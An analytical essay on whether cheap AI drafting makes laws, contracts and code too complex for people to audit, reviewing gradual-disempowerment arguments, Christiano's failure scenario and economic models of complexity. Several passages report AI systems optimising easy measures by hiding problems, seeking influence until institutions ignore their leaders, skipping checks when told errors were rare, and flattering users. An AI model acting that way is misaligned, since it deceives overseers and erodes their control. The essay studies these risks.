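# Cheap AI drafting and whether people can still understand their institutions

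## What the worry is and what would have to be true

AI models can write a contract, a bill or a computer program in minutes, but the people who must answer for the result still need hours to check it. The clearest measurements come from OpenAI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 220 tasks of the kind professionals do at a desk, across 44 occupations. An experienced professional needed 404 minutes on average to complete one. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, was 90 times faster, taking about four and a half minutes, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review its version. The draft cost about 76 cents and the review $86. These are averages over many kinds of office work, including slide decks and spreadsheets, and the 404 minutes rest on the professionals' own estimates, but the gap between drafting and review is so wide that it would remain even if either number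 were well off.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that a person who reviews every AI draft can finish at most about 3.6 times faster than by hand, however good the drafts are, because the review itself takes time. Only people who check less can save more time than that.

Institutions act by applying texts like these. A court enforces a contract, an agency applies a regulation, and a bank's software blocks or releases a payment. The worry is that cheap drafting will let the texts grow beyond what people can examine, so that legislators, managers and citizens approve texts they do not understand and later find they cannot change them. Tocqueville had a version of this fear in 1840, when he imagined a state that covers society with "a network of small complicated rules". Writers on AI risk now treat it as one route to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence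 over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them step by step, without any AI seizing power.

### Legibility, complexity and audit capacity

In this debate, an institution is legible to the extent that people with realistic time and training can find out what its rules, contracts or code do. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word for the reverse, how well a state can see its subjects. A government makes its population more legible by giving everyone a surname and counting them in a census. Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes official names as a guide for a "stranger", an official who has to identify one person or place without local knowledge. The editors' introduction to the same symposium, *About this Issue*, describes legibility as the ability to know what is really going on in a governed population.

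Here the people are looking at the institution. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, prefers to call this "scrutability" and describes it as something like the inverse of Scott's term. Caputo distinguishes whether outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision from whether they can tell which official or body is responsible for it. Both depend on who is looking. A property lawyer with a free afternoon can find out what a mortgage contract does, but the borrower at the signing table usually can't, which is why the definition mentions time and training.

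Complexity is the number of parts in a text or system and of the dependencies among them. *CompLex* (Vivo, Katz and Ruhl, 2024), a survey of what physicists' methods can do for the study of law, says that a complex system usually has many parts, that these interact mostly with their neighbours, and that the whole behaves in ways nobody wrote into the local rules. Length is only a rough proxy for complexity. A telephone directory is very long but has almost no dependencies. Caputo gives an example from American air-quality law, where regulators took three years to change a single number in the standard for fine particles and wrote a 200-page preamble to justify it. A word count would show a large change, even though the rule itself hardly changed.

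Reading difficulty is a separate issue that depends on how the sentences are written. A drafter can rewrite a tangled clause in short, plain words without changing how it depends on other provisions. The result may be pleasant to read line by line, yet readers may still be unable to work out what the whole document does.

Audit capacity is the amount of text or code that the people responsible for checking it can examine well enough to find what matters. The number of checkers alone does not measure it. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put bills into proper form for the US House of Representatives, had 78 attorneys in the first session of the present Congress, and attorney numbers have risen 59 percent since the Congress that began in 2019. Average experience fell 22 percent over the same period, according to testimony that The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping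 the House office that writes US laws* summarized in August 2026. Together, these changes mean the office's total years of experience still rose by about a quarter. Whether its audit capacity also rose depends on how much work each bill now takes to check. One adviser to the office told Politico that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch.

A text is unread if people could have checked it but did not, and unreadable if they could not have checked it in the time available. British law contains both. Vivo and colleagues cite an estimate of perhaps 50 million words in force, though they add that nobody knows for sure, with about 100,000 new words each month. At 240 words a minute, one person can read a month's additions in about seven hours, so a member of parliament who skips them has left them unread. Reading the whole stock would take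 about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years, so it is unreadable for any individual who needs an answer within a week.

Unread and unreadable text also need different remedies. A duty to read, backed by a penalty, helps only with text that people could read but don't. Unreadable text calls for more time, more readers, a shorter text, or a machine reader, meaning an AI system that reads, summarizes or checks a text on a person's behalf.

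### How checking grows with the text

A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 21 hours, roughly half a working week, to read a 300,000-word bill once without pausing to think. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. Assuming four tokens for every three words, one copy of the model would write the bill in about two hours, not counting any reasoning it does first. Ten copies, each writing a tenth of the bill at the same time, would need about twelve minutes.

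Reading the bill once is also easier than checking how its clauses change one another's effect. If any two clauses can interact, a bill of *n* clauses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider. A bill of 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs, and a bill with ten times as many clauses has 499,500, about a hundred times as many pairs. At one minute per pair, a checker would need about two working weeks for the shorter bill and a little over four years for the longer one.

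That is an upper limit, and real statutes fall far below it. Vivo and colleagues describe legislation as a tree in which parts contain sections, sections contain paragraphs, and citations link one branch to another. Most clauses mainly affect their neighbours and the few provisions that cite them. A clause on fishing licences and a clause on court fees can sit in the same act without ever affecting each other.

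If each clause interacts with *k* others, a bill of *n* clauses has *nk*/2 interacting pairs. With *k* at 6, a bill of 100 clauses has 300 such pairs and a bill of 1,000 has 3,000. If *k* stays the same as drafters add clauses, the work of checking grows only in proportion to the bill's length, and an institution can keep up by hiring in proportion. But if each new clause also interacts with more of the old ones, checking grows faster than the text does.

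Provisions that interact are not marked as such, though cross-references reveal some of them. Suppose a tax credit shrinks as income rises, and the rules of a housing subsidy count the credit as income. Both affect the same family, but neither provision cites the other, so a checker finds the connection only by thinking about the family. Definitions have the widest reach. A person who works with the House drafting office gave Politico the example, repeated in The Next Web, of a bill that defines a state as one of the fifty states. That definition can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme, and someone reading only the programme's own clauses would see nothing wrong.

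### The five steps

Cheap drafting costs people control only if all of the following hold.

1. AI makes drafting much cheaper.
2. Cheaper drafting makes texts longer and more interdependent.
3. Human audit capacity does not keep pace.
4. Machine readers do not close the gap.
5. What goes unaudited drifts from what people would approve, and they lose the power to correct it.

The conclusion requires every step to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the steps before it, should give the conclusion about 33 percent. Each step can also be partly true, and it can hold in one institution but not in another.

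Step 1, that drafting has become cheaper, needs the least defence. Both OpenAI's timings and the behaviour of governments support it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department's general counsel had told colleagues it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Google's Gemini, for work that can otherwise take months or years. These drafts may be poor, though. In tests by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts preferred GPT-5's version to the human professional's 39 percent of the time.

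Cheaper drafting leads to longer and more tangled texts (step 2) only if somebody wants the extra clauses. A company could instead keep the saving and sign the same contract as before. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier on Security, January 2025) that American legislators do want more detail. Lobbyists press for exceptions, and legislators who distrust the president's agencies write detailed laws to limit what those agencies can do. The essay cites research on laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that major legislation was 65 percent more complex when different parties held Congress and the White House. The researchers measured how precisely Congress had specified the relations among agencies and officials, which is closer to counting dependencies than a page count would be. In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped deferring to agencies'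 readings of vague statutes, which gives Congress another reason to write detailed laws.

All of that concerns demand, and most of it predates AI drafting. Researchers can use economic models to work out when writers gain from complexity, and can count words and cross-references over decades to see whether texts grew. Codebases offer the most direct test, because AI already writes much of the code and researchers can compare codebases before and after it began to.

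The useful evidence on audit capacity (step 3) is staffing, review times and backlogs. These figures are easy to misread. Requests to the House office rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the present Congress, compared with the same days of the previous one, but only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months. That is a modest increase, although a count of requests doesn't measure how much work each one takes. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers the extreme case, in which AI agents issue new rules so fast that people cannot know what the law is at a given moment. No legislature is close to that. Software teams are a better place to look for early signs, since they review code every day and keep records of it.

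Optimists and pessimists disagree most about machine readers (step 4). A model that can write 300,000 words can also read them. Caputo argues that courts, Congress and the public could use AI to question huge administrative records at much lower cost and identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion, so agencies would not have to become simple to be overseen. The Schneier on Security essay makes the same case for legislators, who could ask a model what a bill would do to their districts. If this works, it will matter much less that a person needs 21 hours to read 300,000 words.

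People must then know when to trust the machine reader, which is difficult. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figure through when it was told the true rate. When it was told that the rate was 3 percent, it mostly skipped the checking, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with an error. The test used one model and 40 drafts, and the instructions stated the costs of checking, so the percentages will not carry over to a parliament. The pattern is still a problem for the optimists, because the reviewer was able to do the job. Experiments on how well people and machines understand complex texts, separately and together, are the most relevant to this step.

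Even if the gap stays open, the worry also requires that something bad happens inside it (step 5). A drafter whose interests match the reader's could produce thousands of unread pages that the reader would have signed anyway. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) gives a reason to expect drift in contracts. When a contract does not cover some point, whoever settles the dispute has to supply the missing term, traditionally by looking to what the parties intended. The paper points out that once AI agents have drafted the contract, a model may supply the term just as skilfully, but the intent it tracks is no longer human.

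The claim that people could lose the power to correct their institutions is stronger than the claim of drift. People often correct institutions without reading the rules. If a benefits office stops paying, claimants notice, voters complain, and a new government can repeal the scheme without understanding it. This works as long as people notice the harm and someone can trace it to a rule or an official. It fails when nobody notices the harm, and Kolt quotes Schneier's guess that an AI with the goal of maximum legal profit would find some exploits "simply beyond human comprehension". Kolt contrasts this prospect with the long-standing view of legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz that law should be stable and intelligible enough for people to live by. But Kolt's argument is a forecast about AI that outperforms people generally. The observed cases come from finance and tax, where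 people lost track of what other people had written well before AI wrote any of it, and from governments that have begun drafting rules with AI.

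## The argument that people lose control of institutions they cannot understand

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for the last of the five steps, that people lose the power to correct their institutions. The paper is mostly about work, money and the state, and its short passages on law make sense only as part of the wider argument.

### Why institutions have served people

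Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments and markets serve people fairly well but are not guaranteed to. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, boycotting and going on strike. Institutions also have to keep people reasonably well off, because they cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

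A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If it ruins its people, it loses revenue, and if it orders the police to do something monstrous, some of them may refuse. The paper cites Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states towards more responsive institutions. It contrasts this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need less from their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. The comparison supports the argument only loosely, because Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them.

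The next premise is that AI removes this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all mental work, leaving workers no other jobs to move to. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century. If that share fell towards zero, households would have less to spend, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits, and machines could replace the clerks and police who might have refused an order.

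Competition then favors whoever delegates most, because a company that insists on human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't and may go out of business. By Lijo's calculation, someone who reviews every AI draft can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as by hand, while a rival who skips the review has no such limit. Firms that expect AI to take over a task also stop training people to do it, leaving fewer people who could take the work back. All of this can happen simply because companies and agencies follow their own incentives.

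This premise fits contracts and software better than it fits statutes. A bank that takes a month to approve a contract can lose the deal to a bank that takes a day, but a parliament that spends a year on a bill has no rival that could legislate in its place. Kulveit and colleagues point to military and economic competition between countries. That competition is real, but a country seems unlikely to fall behind because it checks its planning law too carefully.

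All of this is argument, not measurement. The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper. It suggests tracking the complexity of legislation as a stand-in for how well people can understand it, but it gives no figures and doesn't measure how well institutions serve people now. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that the framework depends on this starting level, because it assumes that institutions respond well enough for people to correct them. If they don't, people have less to lose but also weaker means of stopping the loss.

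### What unreadable law adds

Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could go on to draft statutes, interpret them and even decide cases. People would then have less say in making and applying the law. The legal system could also become "increasingly alien", because far more complex law would be harder for people to deal with directly. The paper cites Mireille Hildebrandt's book *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) for this last point.

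In the mild outcome the paper describes, politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". In the severe one, AI drafters write rules that suit machines better than human readers, and citizens can't navigate them without AI help.

Losing touch with the law in this way is different from losing economic leverage. Dockworkers can strike over a pension cut without having read the pension rules, because the port stops anyway. A retired actuary who has read every rule can explain exactly what went wrong and still be ignored, having no work to withhold. People can keep a fair amount of control over an institution they don't understand as long as they can withhold something it needs. Understanding alone will not restore that control if they lose this leverage.

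Laws that people cannot understand do the most damage when people are losing that leverage, because they are then left with legal rights such as votes, shares and pensions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), a critical essay, argues that the end of wages would not leave everyone without economic power. Some people would still own companies and land, and governments could take more than half of any income that AI systems earned and give it to people. Kulveit objected in a reply to the essay that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would be relying on the state for even more. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name although the king has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes.

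People who live on such rights need to know what those rights are worth. An employee with a bad deal can see it on the payslip and can leave. A shareholder may lose out through the combined effect of a new share class, a tax definition and a bankruptcy rule, and not notice until the payments stop. The shareholder then has no work to withhold in response.

Kolt describes several ways law made by superhuman AI could fail people, not all of which involve difficulty understanding it. Courts might issue opinions based on reasoning people cannot understand. A rule could also be clear but impossible to obey, such as a duty to guard against more risks than any person could track. And if AI agents adjusted the rules in real time, there would be no general, public rule for anyone to read. Kolt argues that such rules would no longer be law and would amount to arbitrary power.

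In a footnote, Kolt allows that AI agents might instead make law more consistent, which could strengthen the rule of law. This possibility deserves more attention than a footnote, because people can benefit from consistent law without reading it. If a benefits office always treats like cases alike, an adviser can work out its rules from past clients, or ask about two families that differ only in the number of children and compare the answers. Ordinary people learned much of what they know about the law in roughly this way.

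The method would work on a rule that nobody can read, as long as the rule doesn't change. If it keeps changing, the method fails because last month's cases are no guide to this month's. The method also shows only what the rule does. A claimant who thinks the rule is unjust needs to know the reasons for it, and even a perfectly consistent machine might not provide any that a person could follow.

*The New Complexity Trap*, an essay posted on its author's website in March 2026, makes the gloomier prediction that people will be able to understand the law only through AI, and that the law will then deteriorate until AI has trouble interpreting it too. If so, people could not count on better models to explain what earlier models wrote. This could happen if drafters stop tidying up the law because people no longer read it and complain, and AI still seems able to interpret it. But the law would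 have to become tangled faster than models improve, and models have been improving very fast. AI could also consolidate old statutes, which human drafters rarely have time to do.

### Nobody has ever understood the whole law

No judge, minister or lawyer has ever understood the whole of the law, yet the British have kept a good deal of control over theirs, largely by relying on specialists. Kulveit and colleagues suggest in passing that people may one day need AI's help to take part in some areas of culture, as they already need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Kolt adds that the law has for centuries had to govern corporations and governments, which are also more capable than any individual, and that its record is mixed. If clients can depend on lawyers without losing control of their affairs, perhaps people can depend on AI in the same way. Whether they can depends on what has kept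 the law under control besides people reading it.

Specialists provide safeguards as well as knowledge. A lawyer owes duties to the client, can lose the right to practise by neglecting them, and often faces another lawyer whose job is to find mistakes. For many people, a machine specialist would still be an improvement. The borrower at the signing table who cannot afford a lawyer can ask an AI model what the mortgage does, and would probably get no advice otherwise.

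Machine specialists may all make the same mistakes. Kolt expects legal agents to run on a few underlying models, so an agent drafting a statute and another writing a court's opinion could share values and blind spots. Suppose three lawyers each miss a dangerous clause one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies of a model with the same error rate and identical blind spots would all miss it one time in ten, and adding more copies wouldn't help. The real difference is smaller, because lawyers who attend similar law schools and copy from the same precedents also share some mistakes.

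Human lawyers could catch some of these shared errors, and they may have to, because machines can only check so much. But partners learned their trade as juniors. If firms stop hiring juniors because AI does their work, the firms will eventually run short of people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

Courts reduce how much anyone has to understand. A judge decides one dispute about a few clauses, hears from two parties who each have a reason to explain them, and gives reasons that later readers can use. People can therefore understand even a very long statute a few lines at a time. Courts do worse with harms that come from many provisions at once, or that fall on people who don't know they have a claim. Courts could probably cope with AI advocates. AI judges would be more difficult, because the losing party needs reasons that a person can follow and challenge. Kulveit and colleagues warn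 that any human review of AI decisions may depend on more AI.

People also live comfortably with laws they haven't read because much of the law goes unenforced. Most drivers break some rule every week without being punished. Kolt points out that AI could find and punish even the smallest breach, and that this would make it harder to resist unjust laws or to challenge them before being penalized. Not knowing the rules would also become more harmful, because an AI could start applying an obscure clause to everyone after thirty years without enforcement.

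People need to understand less to use elections than to use courts, since a new government can repeal a self-contained scheme without understanding it. Repeal is harder if other rules depend on the scheme. For instance, repealing a tax credit that a housing subsidy counts as income also changes people's housing support. With thousands of such links, ministers would have to ask a machine what a repeal would disrupt, and they might abandon the repeal when they heard the answer.

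More complex law can also give power to elected representatives. Schneier on Security predicts that American legislators will use AI to keep pace with increasingly complex lawmaking, which would leave the executive branch less discretion. Whether voters gain depends on who chose the detail. Legislators who understand what they are voting for take decisions back from unelected officials, but if they approve whatever the software suggests, the officials lose discretion and no elected representative gains it. Kulveit and colleagues would count that second outcome as a loss, since they see the judgment of human officials as helping to keep a state tied to human values.

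### When people can only judge by results

Someone who can't read the rules can still check their effects. The worry that this check could fail goes back at least to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a forerunner. Christiano starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. AI makes the problem worse because it can search a huge number of ways to improve a score, including ways that defeat the purpose of measuring it.

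Christiano applies this to legislation. Drafters may tune a law so that it seems to address real problems, and eventually the easiest way to do that is to make the problems harder to see. For a while people notice and choose better measures. As the system grows more complex, doing this becomes "too challenging for human reasoning", so people hand the job to machines, which again pursue something easy to measure. Later, when some AI systems seek influence for themselves, leaders may find that they still hold office but their institutions ignore their orders.

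Some results are hard to fake, because people know when they are cold or when their pension hasn't arrived. Christiano's argument is stronger for things that most people know only through statistics, such as whether banks are safe or who really pays a tax. In those areas voters depend on someone having read the rules, and the rules can easily go unread at the same time as the statistics go wrong.

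### Whose machines they are

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is nothing wrong with politicians asking AI what the law is if the AI is well aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably serves people's interests. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to more capable and better-motivated machines could be a grave mistake. The essay accepts that oversight would be a problem, but suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. Its author, who calls the essay rough notes, guesses that everyone losing power even though engineers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

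Kulveit replied by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the government as an institution, officials will end up rubber-stamping decisions that no person really made. If it serves one person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. The critic answered that officials would foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and that they could also ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose power.

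Others in the exchange were less confident. One pointed out that political leaders already choose bad advisers regularly. One of the paper's authors thought that some people would knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaves AI in charge afterwards, and that each such deal would pressure everyone else to do the same. The critic had already tried arguing the other side and found it more convincing than expected. The argument was that companies might be able to build truthful AI and still not sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers would make the companies look bad.

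Kulveit had also offered the British monarchy as an example of formal power that stopped bringing real power. Another commenter replied that the process was hardly quiet, since Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne. The history supports the commenter. It also supports the critic, because it suggests that people at the top notice when someone is taking their power and fight to keep it.

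The critic agrees that once governments no longer need workers, power could concentrate among a small number of owners, executives and officials. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those few would lose it as well. Either way, most citizens would be in much the same position, under rules too complex for them to read and applied by machines accountable to somebody else. A personal AI representative would help if citizens could choose and trust it, and if institutions had to answer its questions. Kulveit and colleagues also list such AI delegates among their remedies, along with a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable to people.

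The critic also argues that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it better and respond with the help of powerful AI. That is true if people recognize the problem early, while institutions still need them and the rules are still simple enough to take apart. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. Meanwhile, drafters would keep adding rules that depend on the existing ones, so each year of delay would make the rules harder to repeal.

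## Economic models of why rules and products become too complex

Economists were studying who gains from complexity long before AI could draft contracts. Their answers depend on what the writer wants from the reader. A bank regulator wants banks to understand its rules, but a litigant may prefer that the other side give up reading, and a politician may only need voters to see that a law has passed.

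### Competing for a reader's time

*The Tragedy of Complexity* (Oehmke and Zawadowski, 2025) models suppliers who want readers to understand what they produce. Several suppliers each design a good, which could be a product, a report or a set of rules, and one reader divides a fixed amount of time among all of them. Each good is worth *v*(*c*, *d*), where *c* is its complexity and *d* is how well the reader understands it. Understanding equals reading time divided by complexity, *d* = *t*/*c*, so a contract that is twice as complex takes twice as much time to understand equally well. Complexity can be useful in itself, because a detailed rule can fit more situations, but the benefits of both complexity and understanding are limited.

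Each supplier chooses how complex to make its good and receives a fixed share of the good's value. A good is worth more when the reader spends more time on it, so each supplier wants more of that time. This leaves less time for other suppliers' goods and lowers their value, but no supplier takes that loss into account. Oehmke and Zawadowski compare the reader's time to grass on a common meadow, which herders overgraze because each considers only their own animals.

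Readers spend the most time on texts of moderate complexity. A very simple text needs little time, and readers give up on a very complex one because even a long effort would teach them little. A supplier can therefore win time by complicating a simple, well-understood text or by simplifying a difficult one. As a result, well-understood goods end up more complex than they should be, and poorly understood goods end up too simple. One of the paper's examples of oversimplification is the question of whether Britain should leave the EU, which campaigners often reduced to the country's gross payment into the EU budget.

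As an invented example, suppose a text's complexity, *c*, is the number of hours one careful reading takes, including the time to follow cross-references. Suppose also that after *t* hours, the reader's understanding is worth *b*(1 − e^(−*t*/*c*)), where *b* is the value of understanding the text fully, and that an hour spent on something else would be worth λ. The reader stops when one more hour of reading would add only λ, which happens when (*b*/*c*)e^(−*t*/*c*) = λ, so *t* = *c*·ln(*b*/(λ*c*)).

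If *b*/λ is 100, perfect understanding would be worth 100 hours of the reader's time. The reader spends 23 hours on a text with a complexity of 10 hours, enough to read it more than twice. Attention peaks at a complexity of 36.8 hours, where the reader also spends 36.8 hours and so reads the text exactly once. The reader spends only 17.9 hours on a text of 80 hours, less than a quarter of one reading, and doesn't open a text of 100 hours or more.

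The same example shows why suppliers choose the wrong level of complexity. Substituting the reader's choice of *t* into the formula makes understanding worth *b* − λ*c*, so each added hour of complexity lowers that value by λ. The supplier shares this loss and allows for it. But someone reading the 10-hour text also spends another 1.3 hours on it for each hour of complexity added, which raises the total loss to 2.3λ. The supplier ignores the extra reading time, which is more than half of the total loss, and so makes the text too complex. With the 80-hour text, each added hour of complexity makes the reader give up sooner, which frees about 0.8 hours for other things. The total loss is then only about 0.2λ, but the supplier still allows for a loss of λ and so simplifies too much.

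Oehmke and Zawadowski apply the model to American banks, which answer to several regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each regulator oversees its own part of the market and ignores the time its rules take from a bank's other work. Banks have large staffs and face heavy fines, so they study the rules closely. This makes bank regulation one of the well-understood goods, which the model predicts will be too complex. A bank can hire more people to read the rules, but those people could have done more useful work.

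The paper cites studies showing that financial regulation has grown longer, which fits the prediction. But regulation could also have grown longer because banking became more complicated and needed more rules. Telling these explanations apart would require an estimate of how complex the rules ought to be, which the paper doesn't include.

The paper suggests two remedies. Regulators could offer a menu of rules at different levels of complexity and let each bank choose. A law would have to require this, because each regulator would gain by leaving out the version that banks would pick. Alternatively, readers could commit in advance to a fixed amount of time for each item. For example, a chief executive might give every division two hours a month regardless of the length of its report, so that no division gains time by padding. The executive would have to know beforehand how much time each division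 deserves.

### What a machine reader changes

Oehmke and Zawadowski assume that complexity has no direct cost for the supplier, so suppliers in their model already write as much as suits them, and cheaper drafting would change nothing. Using AI to read documents would change more, because it would affect how much a person understands after an hour of work. The paper doesn't discuss AI, so both conclusions are inferences from its assumptions.

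Suppose a machine reader doubles the understanding a person gains per hour, and the rest of the invented example stays the same.

| Complexity of the text (hours for one unaided reading) | Hours spent without a machine reader | Share of the value of understanding obtained | Hours spent with a machine reader | Share of the value of understanding obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.0 | 90% | 15.0 | 95% |
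| 36.8 | 36.8 | 63% | 31.1 | 82% |
| 73.6 | 22.6 | 26% | 36.8 | 63% |
| 80 | 17.9 | 20% | 36.7 | 60% |

If the texts stay as they are, the reader is better off with every one of them. But attention now peaks at a complexity of 73.6 instead of 36.8, and a text at the new peak still takes 36.8 hours and leaves the reader with 63 percent of the value. A supplier who cared only about attention would double the text's complexity, which would cancel the whole improvement. Suppliers in the model also care about the value of the good, so most would stop short of that. They would still add some complexity wherever extra detail is useful, because each added hour of it now reduces understanding by only half as much as before.

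Oehmke and Zawadowski prove a related result, which they call the complexity paradox. In a version of the model with identical goods, complexity rises above the best level only when the reader has plenty of time, so better reading capacity can lead to excess complexity. As the reader's time becomes unlimited, the excess disappears, because suppliers and society then want the same amount of detail. This gives some support to optimists about machine readers, provided that the machines become extremely good and that people understand more by using them. Experiments are needed to test whether people do understand more.

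*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to the present situation by treating the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result as separate quantities, so either can fall without the other. It argues that the consequences depend on how fast AI's abilities grow relative to how much people can verify, and it calls the use of AI to verify AI a destabilizing illusion. The paper only sketches these later arguments and leaves the full mathematics for another version.

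### Writing to wear the other side down

Litigants often do not want to be understood. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side's lawyers do better. If AI lets both sides file twice as many motions, neither is closer to winning, and both have twice as much to answer. A side can also win by making the case too expensive for its opponent to continue, even if its arguments are no better.

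Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. A litigant can request far more than it needs, because the other side has to pay for the search. The side producing the documents can also hide a damaging memo among thousands of irrelevant pages. In a story they retell, one litigant printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that opposing lawyers could barely read them and felt sick when they tried.

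Lawyers can search digital files faster than boxes of paper, which could have made all this cheaper, but companies also began to keep far more documents. Each side could then demand more from the other and hide relevant documents among more irrelevant ones. Large American companies reported that their average annual litigation costs rose from $66 million each in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that litigants hand over more than a thousand pages for each one that a court sees.

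This is thin evidence for an arms race. The figures come from companies and lawyers who want narrower discovery, they stop in 2008, and nobody knows what litigation would have cost without computers. Curl and colleagues say the research doesn't allow causal claims. They conclude only that cheaper legal work doesn't automatically bring cheaper results, which the record supports.

More recent evidence comes from people who sue in American federal courts without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compared complaints that show signs of AI drafting with complaints that don't. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed them more often and earlier, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. The comparison shows that a filing's legal polish has become a poor guide to its merit, so judges have to read further before they can dismiss it. It can't show that AI made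 any particular complaint worse, because AI may be attracting weaker cases. People can now file claims they would once have dropped, and a flattering chatbot may persuade them that those claims are good.

Debt collection shows what happens when one side can produce filings easily and the other can't respond. Debt collectors learned to buy unpaid debts in bulk and sue over them with little effort, and the number of these lawsuits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 percent of the people they sue lose because they never respond, though many of the claims have no merit and a response isn't complicated. Some courts handed cases to assistants or ran hearings without a judge. The claims were short enough to check, but they went unread and people lost money.

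Curl and colleagues expect human decision-makers to be the final bottleneck. Even if AI could instantly draft fifty perfect provisions, the company signing the contract would still need time to work out what they meant for its business. Judges would also need time to work through lawsuits. Curl and colleagues quote a very rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel also calculated that moving all American funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30 percent at most.

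A human bottleneck limits complexity only while people insist on understanding what they approve. If a company reads every clause before signing, a long contract delays the deal, which gives the other side a reason to keep it short. That reason disappears if the company signs without reading. Curl and colleagues acknowledge this and call their preference for human involvement a value judgement rather than a prediction.

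The fixed reading time that helps against padded reports would backfire in litigation, because an opponent who knew the other side would spend only ten hours looking could bury a document in more pages than they could read. Page limits work better, and courts already impose them on many filings. Contract length also depends on national habits. American merger agreements have grown much longer over the past few decades, while some scholars argue that German contracts achieve similar results with fewer words. If they are right, fear of being sued explains much of the American preference for long contracts, and cheap drafting does not reduce that fear.

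### Passing laws to look competent

Politicians can gain from passing a useless law. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) models a parliament in which voters can't see who is competent. Competent members sometimes have a good reform to propose, while incompetent members have only useless ones. Voters learn whether a law is good once officials have implemented it. If the term ends first, the politician who passed it still looks like a capable reformer. Officials also take longer to implement laws when too many are waiting.

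In a hypothetical parliament of 400 members, half are competent, and half of the competent members have a good law to propose. If only these 100 act, 100 laws pass and 300 members do nothing. Since 100 of the idle members are competent, voters give an idle member a one-in-three chance of being competent. If officials put 80 percent of waiting laws into practice each term, an incompetent member who passes a useless law has only a 20 percent chance of escaping discovery, and so would do better to stay idle.

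When officials manage only 40 percent, the chance of escaping is 60 percent, and some incompetent members start passing laws. They continue until voters trust active members so little that passing a law no longer helps. By the paper's formulas, incompetent members then pass 50 useless laws each term in addition to the 100 good ones, and the backlog settles at 225 laws instead of 25. If officials slow down whenever the backlog exceeds 100, either situation can last indefinitely.

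A temporary shock can push a country from the good situation into the bad one. Early elections can do this by giving voters less time to learn. A burst of good laws can do it too, because officials also have to carry those out. A parliament that used AI to pass many good reforms at once could therefore make the civil service worse and later cause more useless laws to be passed. But AI could also help officials put laws into practice faster, which would expose useless ones sooner and discourage politicians from passing them.

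Gratton and colleagues tested the idea on more than 75,000 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016. Italian politics became much less stable after the Cold War, and parliament's average output rose from 261,000 words of law per quarter to 475,000. Germany had no similar break. The average Italian law also came to cite 11.7 other laws, up from 6.2, but it grew from under four pages to nearly thirteen. Citations per page therefore fell, so the higher count doesn't by itself show that laws became more interdependent.

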